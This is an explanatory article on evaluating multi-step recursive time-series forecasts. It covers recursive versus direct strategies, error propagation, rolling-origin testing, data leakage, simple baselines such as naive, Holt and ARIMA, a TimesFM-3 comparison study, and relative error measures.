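# Evaluating multi-step recursive time-series forecasts with relative error, directional accuracy and interval coverage

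## How recursive forecasts are made and tested

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as monthly unemployment or the daily closing value of a share index. Forecasting means estimating future values from past ones. Many users need several future values. A grid operator may want to know the amount of sunlight at fifteen-minute intervals over the next three hours, and a central bank may want to know inflation for each of the next 24 months. A common method is to build a model that predicts only the next value and apply it repeatedly, each time treating the latest prediction as if it were data. This produces a recursive forecast, which economists usually call an iterated forecast.

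Evaluating a recursive forecast requires more than one measure. Relative error compares the size of the forecast errors with that of the actual values. Mean directional accuracy is the share of forecasts that correctly predict a rise or a fall. Interval coverage is the share of actual values that fall within a range the forecaster gave in advance. A forecast can score well on any of these measures and still be no better than a simple baseline, such as repeating the last known value, so its scores mean little without the baseline's scores on the same data.

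The forecast origin is the last observed time point, and the horizon, h, is the number of steps forecast ahead. "Step q" means one of those steps, and a window is one origin together with the h values forecast from it. The same example is used throughout, with a horizon of four. The last observation is 100, and the next four actual values are 102, 101, 104 and 106. Forecast A is the naive forecast, which repeats the last value, 100, at every step. Forecast B is a trend line that rises by 2 a step.

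| Step | Actual | Forecast A | Forecast B | Size of A's miss | Size of B's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 | 104 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 104 | 100 | 106 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 106 | 100 | 108 | 6 | 2 |

Both forecasts are trivially recursive. A applies the one-step rule "the next value equals this one", and B applies the rule "add 2".

### From one step to many

A less trivial one-step model is a function f that takes the last d values and returns a prediction of the next. Write y(t) for the value at the origin and ŷ for a prediction. With d = 3, the first four steps run:

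- Step 1: ŷ(t+1) = f( y(t), y(t−1), y(t−2) )
- Step 2: ŷ(t+2) = f( ŷ(t+1), y(t), y(t−1) )
- Step 3: ŷ(t+3) = f( ŷ(t+2), ŷ(t+1), y(t) )
- Step 4: ŷ(t+4) = f( ŷ(t+3), ŷ(t+2), ŷ(t+1) )

Each step of a recursive forecast drops the oldest input and puts the newest prediction first. With d inputs, the model uses only its own predictions from step d + 1 onwards. Hans and Klages (2018) write out this scheme for twelve fifteen-minute steps in *Very Short Term Time-Series Forecasting of Solar Irradiance Without Exogenous Inputs*. With three inputs, nine of the twelve predictions use no observations directly.

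A direct forecast avoids the feedback by using a separate model for each step, ŷ(t+q) = f_q( y(t), …, y(t−d+1) ), so every prediction starts from real data. This requires h models instead of one, each with slightly fewer training examples than the one before. With 60 observations and three inputs, the one-step model has 57 training examples and the twelve-step model has 46. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011) point out in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* that, because nothing ties the h models together, the forecasts can form a broken curve even where a smooth trend would be best.

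### How an error carries forward

The simplest model with memory is the first-order autoregression, AR(1), in which each value is a fixed coefficient times the previous value, plus a random shock. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.9, the forecaster has estimated 0.8, and the series stands at 10. Averaged over all possible shocks, the next three values are 9, 8.1 and 7.29, while the recursive forecasts are 8, 6.4 and 5.12.

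| Step | Expected path | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6.40 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 6.56 | 4.10 | 2.47 |
| 7 | 4.78 | 2.10 | 2.69 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.12 | 1.10 |

For a stationary AR(1), one whose coefficient lies between −1 and 1, a biased estimate of the coefficient makes the forecast diverge exponentially only if the estimate falls outside those bounds. Suppose the series starts at 10 and the true coefficient is 0.9. An estimate of 0.8 puts the forecast off by 1.0 at the first step and about 2.7 at the seventh, but the gap then closes because both paths approach zero. An estimate of 1.02 would carry the forecast to nearly 14,000 by step 365. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) therefore overstates the risk when it warns that even a minor bias in the coefficient leads to "exponential divergence" over a daily horizon of 365 steps. With the estimate of 0.8,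 the gap does keep growing as a share of the expected value, from 11% at step 1 to 56% at step 7, which matters for any measure that divides by the size of the series.

Shocks add a second source of error, which better estimates cannot remove. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and the coefficient is known to be exactly 0.9, the root-mean-square error is still about 1.0 at step 1 and 2.0 at step 7. Error that grows with the horizon therefore does not prove that a model is bad.

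### Why a good one-step model can still be biased

With the right coefficient, recursion in an AR(1) model gives the true mean of each future value. Recursion with a nonlinear model f does not guarantee this. At step 2, the model receives only its mean prediction for step 1, but the actual step-1 value will vary around that mean. If f is curved, the average of f over the possible step-1 values differs from f evaluated at their average.

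A recursive two-step forecast can be too low on average even when the one-step model is exactly right. For example, a series might move from y to f(y) = 7.5 + y²/40 plus a shock of +4 or −4 with equal chance. If the series is now at 10, the step-1 prediction is f(10) = 10, which is the correct average. The recursion then uses that 10 as its input and predicts 10 again for step 2. But the actual step-1 value will be 6 or 14. Since f(6) = 8.4 and f(14) = 12.4, the true average at step 2 is 10.4, and the forecast is 0.4 too low.

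Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, use a Taylor expansion to derive the general size of this bias. It is half the variance of the shocks times the second derivative of f, which in the example gives ½ × 16 × 0.05 = 0.4. More training data does not shrink it. A direct model fitted to the same unlimited data would have almost no bias, because it learns the step-2 average without first forecasting step 1. They also show that when f is curved, uncertainty in the fitted one-step model affects the bias at step 2, so a noisy fit can make the forecast systematically wrong as well as erratic.

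One remedy keeps the one-step model. In *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, Politis and Wu (2023) draw a random shock at every step, feed the resulting value back into the model, and repeat the process to simulate many futures. The mean of those futures at step q is the forecast that minimises squared error, and the median minimises absolute error. When the shock distribution is unknown, they resample the model's past errors. In the example above, half the simulated paths would pass through 6 and half through 14, and their mean would settle at 10.4.

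### When each strategy does better

Linear models have no bias from curvature, and the choice between a recursive and a direct forecast depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that it has the right form and enough inputs to match the process behind the data. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, prove for linear systems that a well-specified one-step model, applied recursively, reaches the lowest error as data accumulate. A direct model has more parameters to learn, and their number grows with the horizon. The direct model can still have lower error when the forecaster has only partial or noisy observations of the system.

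Noisy readings can make recursive forecasts less accurate because the recursion discounts for the noise at every step. For example, if the true state follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and measurement noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the readings, the best one-step forecast from a single reading is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that reading, where 0.8 is the discount for noise. The best four-step forecast applies the discount only once, giving 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52 of the reading. The recursion applies it four times, giving 0.72⁴, or about 0.27. A direct model would also give about 0.52, and a recursion with enough past readings to average out the noise would come close.

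Real data support both halves of this. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested the two strategies on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. They divided the mean squared error of the direct forecast by that of the recursive one, so a ratio above 1 favours recursion. With twelve lags (past values used as inputs), the average ratio was 1.01 at three months and 1.10 at 24. With four lags, it was 0.99 and 1.05. The exception was a group of 35 series on prices, wages and money, where direct forecasts with four lags reduced the squared error by 13% on average at twelve months. That advantage disappeared when both methods used twelve lags. Old values of these series stay informative for a long time, so a recursion with few lags is misspecified in much the same way as the noisy AR(1).

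Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the common view that recursive forecasts are biased but stable and direct forecasts are unbiased but erratic. They show that, for a linear model with two lags, some one-step model can reproduce by recursion any two-step forecast a direct model could make. They conclude that linear recursion adds no structural bias, which seems too broad. With one lag, the two-step coefficient of a recursion is the square of the one-step coefficient, so it can never be negative, whereas a direct model's can. Even when a suitable one-step model exists, ordinary fitting may not choose it, because it minimises the one-step error. *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?* traces the differences in performance mainly to the method of fitting, which is consistent with the two-lag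 result. An intermediate option, which Somalwar and colleagues also study, is to fit a one-step model to its recursive errors over the whole horizon.

For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues argue that either recursive or direct forecasts can have the larger bias, because applying a nonlinear function twice produces shapes that a direct model of the same type cannot represent. They tested this with a deliberately tiny neural network on ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity-transformer readings. Over 50 random starts, recursion had a lower average error but a larger spread of errors. The test used a horizon of only two steps, so it shows that the reversal can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

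Larger comparisons have not settled which method is best. Ben Taieb and colleagues reviewed the earlier studies and found them contradictory. In their own test on 111 series from a forecasting competition, models that output several steps at once gave the best results. *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* offers the closest thing to a rule of thumb. Recursion does better when estimation error is the main problem, as with short samples and long horizons, and direct forecasts may do better when the model misrepresents the dynamics. Nobody knows in advance which problem is larger for a given series, so the choice has to be made by testing.

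### Rolling the origin forward

In the crudest test, the forecaster holds back the end of the series, forecasts it once and scores the result. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, call this a fixed-origin setup. They point out that a single series gives only one forecast per step, and that the score may reflect something peculiar to that period, such as a holiday season. The example in the table is a fixed-origin test and has these weaknesses. If the series had dipped after the origin, A might have won.

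In rolling-origin evaluation, the forecaster trains a model on the first m observations, forecasts the next h, and moves the origin forward by one, repeating this until the forecast window ends at the last observation. An expanding training set gains one observation at each move and keeps all the earlier ones, which suits short series, where every observation counts. Marcellino and colleagues used this approach, forecasting January to December 1985 with models they had selected and estimated on data through December 1984. A sliding training set keeps its length fixed by dropping the oldest observation at each move. It suits series whose behaviour has changed, since old data would then be misleading. The forecaster need not refit the model at every origin, and many machine-learning models take in the new values but are retrained only occasionally.

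The first origin is observation m and the last is observation n − h, so there are n − h − m + 1 windows. For example, ten years of monthly data (n = 120), a first training set of five years (m = 60) and a one-year horizon (h = 12) give 49 windows.

Those 49 windows provide much less evidence than 49 separate trials would. Successive windows share eleven of their twelve target months, and only five windows fit into the test period without overlapping. In the running example, the next origin would be the observed 102, and its window would contain 101, 104 and 106 again, plus one new value. A surprise in any month therefore affects the errors of up to twelve windows. Clark and McCracken (2001), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, note that multi-step errors are correlated in this way even when the model is well specified. Any test of whether one model is really more accurate than another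 has to allow for this correlation.

### How future data leak in

A test is only useful if the model uses, at each origin, only information that a forecaster could have had then. Rolling evaluation makes this hard to check. Test data legitimately join the training set as the origin moves forward, so an outsider cannot easily tell when they have been added too early. Hewamalage and colleagues warn in particular against preprocessing the whole series before splitting it.

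Scaling is the usual way that later values leak into the training data. Suppose that 100, the last observation at the origin of the running example, is also the highest value so far, and that the analyst divides the full series by its maximum, 106. The last observation becomes 0.943. Because the scaled values are supposed to run up to 1, the training data now contain a hint that the series is about to rise by 6%. Smoothing leaks later values more directly. A centred three-point average at the origin is the mean of the previous value, 100 and 102, and 102 is the value to be forecast. Splitting the full series into trend and seasonal parts raises the same problem. The analyst can reliably prevent this by computing every mean, maximum and smoothed value afresh at each origin, from the training data alone.

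Recursion adds another way for future data to leak into a forecast. If the code feeds the model actual values from after the origin instead of its own predictions, a four-step forecast becomes four one-step forecasts. For forecast B's rule, "add 2", the predictions would become 102, 104, 103 and 106, and the misses 0, 3, 1 and 0. The total miss would fall from 7 to 4, and the plotted line would follow the data more closely because the later predictions use values that were not available at the origin.

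### Scores per step and scores over the horizon

A rolling evaluation produces a grid of errors, with one row per window and one column per step. Hans and Klages average down each column to get a separate root-mean-square error for each of their twelve steps. The other common approach is to pool the errors from all h steps into a single score.

A forecast can have the lower pooled error and still be worse at a particular step. In the running example, A misses by 3.25 on average over the horizon and B by 1.75. B is closer at steps 1, 3 and 4, but A is closer at step 2. The pooled figure would mislead someone who needs only the step-2 value, though one window is far too little to show that A is reliably better at that step.

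Pooling also gives the most weight to the steps with the largest errors, which are usually the late ones. Step 4 alone accounts for 6 of the 13 points of A's total error. Over long horizons, the pooled score mixes tasks that have little in common. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a 400-step forecast, where the last steps may depend entirely on trend and seasonality, while step 1 depends mostly on the latest few values. A model that gets the trend right can have a good pooled score and still be useless for predicting the next step.

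## What the simple baselines predict

Most comparisons of multi-step forecasts use some of the same few baselines: the naive forecast, the drift method, Holt's linear trend, the damped trend and ARIMA. They differ mainly in the shape of the forecast path from the origin to the horizon, and on some series two of them produce the same path.

### Flat lines and straight lines

In symbols, the naive forecast for step q is:

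ŷ(t+q) = y(t)

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last observed value from the same season. With m observations per cycle (12 for monthly data), the forecast for the first m steps is ŷ(t+q) = y(t+q−m), so the forecast for next March is the most recent March value. After that, the same m values repeat.

The drift method adds the average past change at every step:

ŷ(t+q) = y(t) + q × (y(t) − y(1)) / (t − 1)

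The average change depends only on the first and last observations, so the forecast extends the straight line that joins them. Forecast B in the running example is a drift forecast if the series began at 80, ten steps before the origin. If it had begun at 90, the slope would be 1 instead of 2, whatever the values in between.

### Holt's method and the damped trend

Holt's method keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, ℓ, and of its trend per step, b. Each new observation updates both:

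- Level: ℓ(t) = α y(t) + (1 − α)(ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1))
- Trend: b(t) = β (ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)) + (1 − β) b(t−1)
- Forecast: ŷ(t+q) = ℓ(t) + q b(t)

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values make the estimates react faster to new data. The forecast is again a straight line, but recent changes affect its slope more than old ones do. Without the trend equation, the method becomes simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line at the estimated level.

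The damped trend method shrinks the trend by a factor φ at each step:

ŷ(t+q) = ℓ(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^q) b(t)

The same factor φ multiplies b(t−1) in the two updating equations. With φ = 1 this is Holt's method. When φ is below 1, the forecast levels off towards ℓ(t) + b(t) φ/(1 − φ). The textbook section *7.2 Trend methods* gives 0.8 to 0.98 as the usual range for φ. The total future growth is 4 times the current trend at 0.8 and 49 times at 0.98, where the forecast is hard to tell from a straight line over a short horizon.

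In the running example, with a level of 100, a trend of 2 and φ = 0.9, the forecasts are:

| Step | Actual | Naive (A) | Drift or Holt (B) | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 100 | 102 | 101.8 |
| 2 | 101 | 100 | 104 | 103.4 |
| 3 | 104 | 100 | 106 | 104.9 |
| 4 | 106 | 100 | 108 | 106.2 |
| Total miss | | 13 | 7 | 3.7 |

One window cannot show that damping is better in general, but there is older evidence that it often is. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) tested damping on 1,001 series and found that it improved on a linear trend, particularly at long horizons.

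### ARIMA and automatic order selection

Three numbers describe an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. ARIMA(1,1,2) uses one past value, differences the series once (replacing each value with its change from the previous one), and uses two past shocks. It forecasts several steps ahead recursively, setting all future shocks to zero.

At long horizons, the forecast from an ARIMA(p,d,q) model depends mostly on d, the number of times the series is differenced. Without differencing, a stationary model's forecast returns to the mean of the series. With one difference, the forecast levels off, or approaches a sloping line if the model includes a constant. With two differences, it becomes a straight line even without a constant. For example, if a series has just risen by 2 to reach 100, an ARIMA(1,1,0) with coefficient 0.5 forecasts further rises of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which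 is exactly a damped trend with φ = 0.5.

Few forecasters now pick the three numbers by hand. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, describe the search in one widely used program, AutoARIMA. It first decides how often to difference the series, at most twice, using unit-root tests, which check whether shocks shift the series permanently. It then searches stepwise over models with up to five past values and five past shocks, plus seasonal terms, with a cap of five terms in all. The model with the lowest AICc wins:

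AICc = −2 log L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood of the training data under the fitted model, k is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of observations. The last term penalises extra parameters more heavily in short series. With five parameters, it adds 3.3 when n = 24 and 0.3 when n = 200. The likelihood depends on one-step errors, so the search does not directly optimise accuracy at the horizon.

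Automatic order selection also reduces accuracy. Ebrahim and colleagues compared AutoARIMA with an ARIMA model that had the true orders and only needed to estimate the coefficients. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error was 10 to 14% higher. Baselines labelled "ARIMA" in a results table can therefore differ quite a bit in strength.

### Two names for one forecast

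ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant is y(t+1) = y(t) + shock. Setting future shocks to zero gives a forecast of y(t) at every horizon, which is the naive forecast. Adding a constant, which the usual fit sets to the average past change, gives the drift method. If the ARIMA and naive columns of a results table agree to the last digit, the automatic search probably selected ARIMA(0,1,0).

Holt's method corresponds to ARIMA(0,2,2). To see this, write e(t) for the one-step error, y(t) − ℓ(t−1) − b(t−1). The updating equations become:

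- ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + α e(t)
- b(t) = b(t−1) + αβ e(t)

Differencing y twice removes the level and the trend and leaves only errors:

y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2) = e(t) − (2 − α − αβ) e(t−1) + (1 − α) e(t−2)

The left side is a series differenced twice and the right side contains two past shocks, which is the definition of ARIMA(0,2,2). *Exponential Smoothing Trend*, from the NCSS software documentation, gives the same equivalence. The forecasts can still differ a little, because programs start the two methods differently and an ARIMA fit may estimate coefficients that no α and β between 0 and 1 would produce.

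A paper that reports beating "ARIMA and Holt" may thus have beaten nearly the same forecast twice. It should report the ARIMA orders that the search selected, because readers can't tell otherwise.

### Why the naive forecast can be unbeatable

A driftless random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a shock that averages zero whatever has happened before. Its value at step q is y(t) plus the sum of q shocks. If each shock has variance σ² and a rival model forecasts y(t) + c, where c is anything the model can compute from past data, then

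expected squared error = qσ² + c²

The cross term is zero because the shocks average zero given the past. The error is smallest when c = 0, so no model has a lower expected squared error than the naive forecast.

If the running example were a random walk with σ = 2, the naive forecast would have an expected squared error of 16 at step 4. Forecast B adds 8 to the last value, so its expected squared error would be 16 + 64 = 80. With normally distributed shocks, B would still be closer to the actual value than A at step 4 about one time in six. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that any gain over the naive forecast on such a series is pure chance, and that this should become clear with a large enough dataset. They list share prices, wind power and wind speed as close to random walks. On series like these, real improvements over the naive forecast are often only a few per cent.

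Even when a random walk does drift, the naive forecast can have a lower expected squared error than the drift method. If the true average change is μ per step, the naive forecast's expected squared error is qσ² + q²μ². The drift method removes the second term but has to estimate μ from t − 1 changes, which adds q²σ²/(t − 1). It is therefore more accurate on average only if |μ| > σ/√(t − 1). With σ = 2 and 101 observations, that threshold is 0.2 per step.

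The same limit applies to large pre-trained models, which are neural networks trained once on many series and then used to forecast new series without further fitting. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the strongest, Chronos-2, on simulated random walks. Its mean absolute error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value.

### Turning points and seasons

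Holt's method overshoots when a trend reverses, because its trend estimate is an average over the past and takes several observations to change sign. Suppose a series has risen steadily by 2 a step to 100 and then starts to fall by 2 a step. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the trend estimate is 2 at the peak, 1.6 after the first fall, 1.04 after the second and 0.46 after the third, and it becomes negative after the fourth.

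This error grows with the horizon. After the first fall, from 100 to 98, Holt's four-step forecast is 106.4, which is 16.4 above the actual value of 90. The naive forecast, 98, is too high by 8, about half as much. Holt's method can look excellent in a test period without a turning point and poor in one that contains a peak, which is another reason to use many forecast origins.

The naive forecast is a weak baseline for seasonal data. A naive forecast of a shop's sales from a December origin repeats the Christmas peak for the next twelve months. Any model with a seasonal pattern will beat it easily, but doing so shows little more than that the sales are seasonal. Hewamalage and colleagues have found papers at leading conferences that compare new models with non-seasonal baselines on seasonal series over long horizons.

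The seasonal naive forecast is the obvious remedy, but it can be weak because it ignores any growth over the past year. Naive2 instead removes the seasonal pattern, applies the naive forecast and then restores the pattern. Ebrahim and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 monthly series. The seasonal naive forecast had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 1.31, and Naive2 had 1.09. MASE is the mean absolute error divided by the naive method's mean absolute error on the training data, or by the seasonal naive method's when the data are seasonal.

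### What makes a baseline fair

A fair comparison gives every method the same data and the same forecast origins. In the running example, suppose a new model is allowed to forecast steps 2 to 4 from the next origin, 102, while the baseline still forecasts from 100. Moving to the later origin would cut even the naive method's total miss on those three values from 11 to 7. Refitting can create a similar gap. Forecasters usually refit ARIMA and exponential smoothing at every origin, so a test that fits them only at the first origin makes them weaker than they would be in use.

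Models should also be tuned comparably. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every model on absolute error but train only the proposed model to minimise it, while the competitors minimise squared error. Part of the resulting gain comes from the training target and would disappear if the competitors were trained on the same target.

Software can also make a baseline less accurate. Ebrahim and colleagues ran automatic exponential smoothing on the same 200 seasonal series in two packages. The Python version had a MASE of 2.41 and the R version 1.04, because the Python optimiser had set the seasonal weight near zero. A researcher with only the Python result would have mistaken a new model's improvement over this failed fit for an improvement over exponential smoothing.

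Pre-trained models raise a further difficulty because their training data may include the test series. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data.

The naive forecast belongs in every comparison. It has no parameters to tune and takes one line of code, so nobody can weaken it by accident. If the ARIMA fit is bad, a model can be 10% better than ARIMA and still be worse than the naive forecast, which readers would miss without the naive score.

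### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

The simulation study by Ebrahim and colleagues is the most careful recent comparison of simple methods with a pre-trained model, TimesFM-3. Google Research released this 330-million-parameter network on 31 August 2026. It forecasts the whole horizon in one pass rather than recursively.

The researchers generated 7,200 new series from nine processes, so the model could not have seen them in training. Five of the processes fit a classical model exactly: an AR(1), two other non-seasonal ARIMA processes, a seasonal ARIMA process, and an exponential-smoothing process with trend and season. Three fit neither ARIMA nor exponential smoothing. These are a level with a sudden jump, S-shaped growth that saturates, and intermittent demand, where most values are zero. The last is an AR(1) whose shocks vary in size over time. The researchers generated 200 series for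 each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), which gave 36 scenarios, each with a horizon of 12.

The classical methods' inputs included whether the data were monthly, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers. The table divides each method's MASE by that of the best method in the same scenario. Theta combines a trend line with exponential smoothing, AutoETS chooses among exponential-smoothing models, and the combination averages the forecasts of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA.

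| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst ratio occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Saturating growth, 48 observations |

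AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 performed almost equally well in a typical scenario. TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 scenarios and AutoARIMA in 9. TimesFM-3's advantage was in its worst-case performance, a summary the researchers defined only after they had set their protocol.

That advantage is smaller than it looks. With 24 monthly observations, the data cover only two seasonal cycles, and AutoARIMA fitted a non-seasonal model to every series. The seasonal naive forecast, which estimates no parameters, had the lowest error in both two-cycle scenarios. AutoARIMA's worst ratio in the other scenarios is 1.62, so a forecaster who used AutoARIMA but switched to seasonal naive when only two cycles were available would have had the same worst ratio. This rule benefits from hindsight, but applying it requires only the length of the series and the calendar.

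The researchers found further support for this reading when they repeated the study with random parameters and made the classical methods test for seasonality instead of giving them the period. The worst ratios were then nearly equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for AutoARIMA. In AutoARIMA's worst scenario, the best competitor was weaker because the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the period, but AutoARIMA itself had not improved.

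AutoARIMA's error on the seasonal ARIMA data was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's with at least four cycles. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 on this data at every length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of eight seasonal scenarios.

On intermittent demand, a forecast of zero at every step had a MASE of 0.67 to 0.72, better than TimesFM-3 (0.68 to 0.78) and AutoARIMA (0.92 to 1.00). MASE uses absolute error, which is lowest for a forecast of the median, and the median was zero because about 70% of the values were zero. A shop that ordered stock on that forecast would run out. Under squared error, the plain average of past demand beat TimesFM-3's standard forecast at every length. Even a useless forecast can score best on a measure that suits it, so it is worth including one as a baseline.

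TimesFM-3's 80% prediction intervals contained 80 to 83% of actual values when averaged over the nine processes, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. Coverage differed from the nominal level by an average of 4.7 percentage points per scenario for TimesFM-3 and 6.6 for AutoARIMA.

TimesFM-3's robustness did not extend to other pre-trained models or to long horizons. The worst ratios of four others ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, about the same as AutoARIMA's or higher. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding the saturating process, TimesFM-3's worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. On saturating series that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its MASE there was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last value.

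### Results on real series

The same study used 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that its top entries combined several methods. The M4 score averages two relative errors, scaled so that Naive2 scores 1. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, the combination of three classical methods 0.868 and AutoARIMA 0.891. Four M4 entries from 2018 scored 0.831 to 0.849, better than every pre-trained model. When Ebrahim and colleagues used up to three origins per series, they found no detectable difference between TimesFM-3 and either AutoARIMA or the combination.

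History length mattered again. With every method limited to the last 24 months of data, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, the combination 1.10 and AutoARIMA 1.18. The M4 data have been public for years, so they may be in the training data of some of the pre-trained models.

A test on 101 US macroeconomic series avoids most of that problem. Every method forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026, which fall after TimesFM-3's documented training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest mean MASE at 0.540, followed by the combination at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607. The differences among these three were not statistically significant. A few series account for much of TimesFM-3's deficit, and on some of them, such as short-term interest rates after the 2024 cuts, it extended the recent movement much too far. TimesFM-3 significantly beat seasonal naive, which scored 0.896, but seasonal naive is a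 weak baseline for trending economic data because its values are a year old. The published results omit the plain naive forecast, so it is unclear how much any of the methods improved on it.

Other tests from 2026 also give mixed results. Ghoroghchian and colleagues built series with obvious continuations, such as straight lines, waves and exponential growth. Three pre-trained models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, tended to drift back towards the historical mean and to underpredict exponential growth. The researchers also forecast the flow of the Delaware River with Chronos-2 and with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters. Chronos-2 was clearly better when both models had only the river's own history, with a MASE of 7.16 against 8.82. Adding readings from a gauge about 14 hours upstream improved DLinear by more than Chronos-2's initial lead, and the two models then scored about the same,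 with 6.69 for DLinear and 6.74 for Chronos-2.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) treated the accuracy of 19 language models on 12 dated collections of test questions as time series and predicted the next period's accuracy. The naive forecast had about a third less error than the average of all past scores on annual data, and about a fifth less on monthly data. On the monthly data, ARIMA, simple exponential smoothing, the damped trend, linear extrapolation and Chronos-2 all beat the naive forecast. A likely reason is that monthly scores contain sampling noise. The naive forecast carries all of the latest month's noise forward, whereas smoothing averages much of it out.

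Very short series are hard to forecast with any method and hard to learn from. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts new enrolments at one university a year ahead, from two series of 19 annual values. The smallest Chronos-Bolt model ranked first for domestic students. A version of Moirai ranked first for international students, but which version depended on whether the models also received search-engine data. Each ranking rests on fewer than 19 forecasts per series, and with ten pre-trained variants compared, one could easily have come first by luck.

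## Relative error: what the error is divided by

An error of 5 is small for a share index near 6,000 but large for a daily count of deaths near 10. To compare accuracy across series, or across quiet and busy periods of one series, forecasters divide the error by the size of the actual values over the whole horizon, the actual value at each step, or the error of a baseline. All three results are called "relative error", but they can rank the same two forecasts differently.

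### The formulas

*rfBLT* (2025), a comparison of a new recursive forecaster with ARIMA, Holt's method and several machine-learning models, defines the relative error of a window as

relative error = √( Σ (y(t+q) − ŷ(t+q))² / Σ y(t+q)² )

where both sums run over the steps q = 1 to h. The score is undefined only if every actual value in the window is zero, so an isolated zero does no harm.

With a horizon of one step, each sum has a single term and the formula becomes |y − ŷ| / |y|, the absolute percentage error. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages this ratio over all steps. MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero, and an actual value close to zero can produce a ratio that outweighs all the others.

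A baseline ratio divides the model's error by the baseline's error on the same windows. Theil's U, a version from economics, uses root-mean-square errors and the naive forecast:

U = √( Σ (y(t+q) − ŷ(t+q))² / Σ (y(t+q) − y(t))² )

A value of U below 1 means the model had a smaller error than the naive forecast. On a single window, U is unstable if the series stays close to its starting value, and undefined if the series does not move at all. Summing the errors over many windows before dividing makes both problems much less likely.

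Taking the ratio separately at each step is riskier because the naive forecast's error at a single step can be zero. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, propose this ratio and call it the relative absolute error. If a model forecasts 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115, the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. If the actual value had been 105, the ratio would have been 15/0. Armstrong and Collopy handle such cases by replacing ratios above 10 with 10 and ratios below 0.01 with 0.01.

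MASE takes its denominator from the training data:

MASE = (mean of |y − ŷ| over the forecasts) / (mean of |y(i) − y(i−1)| over the training data)

The denominator is zero only if the training values never change.

"Relative error" can also mean the error divided by the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) both use the term this way, so it helps to check the formulas before comparing figures from two papers.

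### What happens when the level changes

In the running example, A's squared errors add up to 57 and B's to 17. The squared actual values add up to 42,657, so A's relative error is √(57/42,657) = 0.0366 and B's is 0.0200. Adding 900 to every past and future value also raises both forecasts by 900. Their errors stay the same, but their relative errors fall to 0.0038 and 0.0021.

| Measure | A | B | A after adding 900 | B after adding 900 |
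|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.0366 | 0.0200 | 0.0038 | 0.0021 |
| MAPE | 3.11% | 1.70% | 0.32% | 0.17% |
| Theil's U | 1 | 0.546 | 1 | 0.546 |
| MASE | 1.63 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.88 |

The MASE figures assume that the training data moved by an average of 2 a step, up or down.

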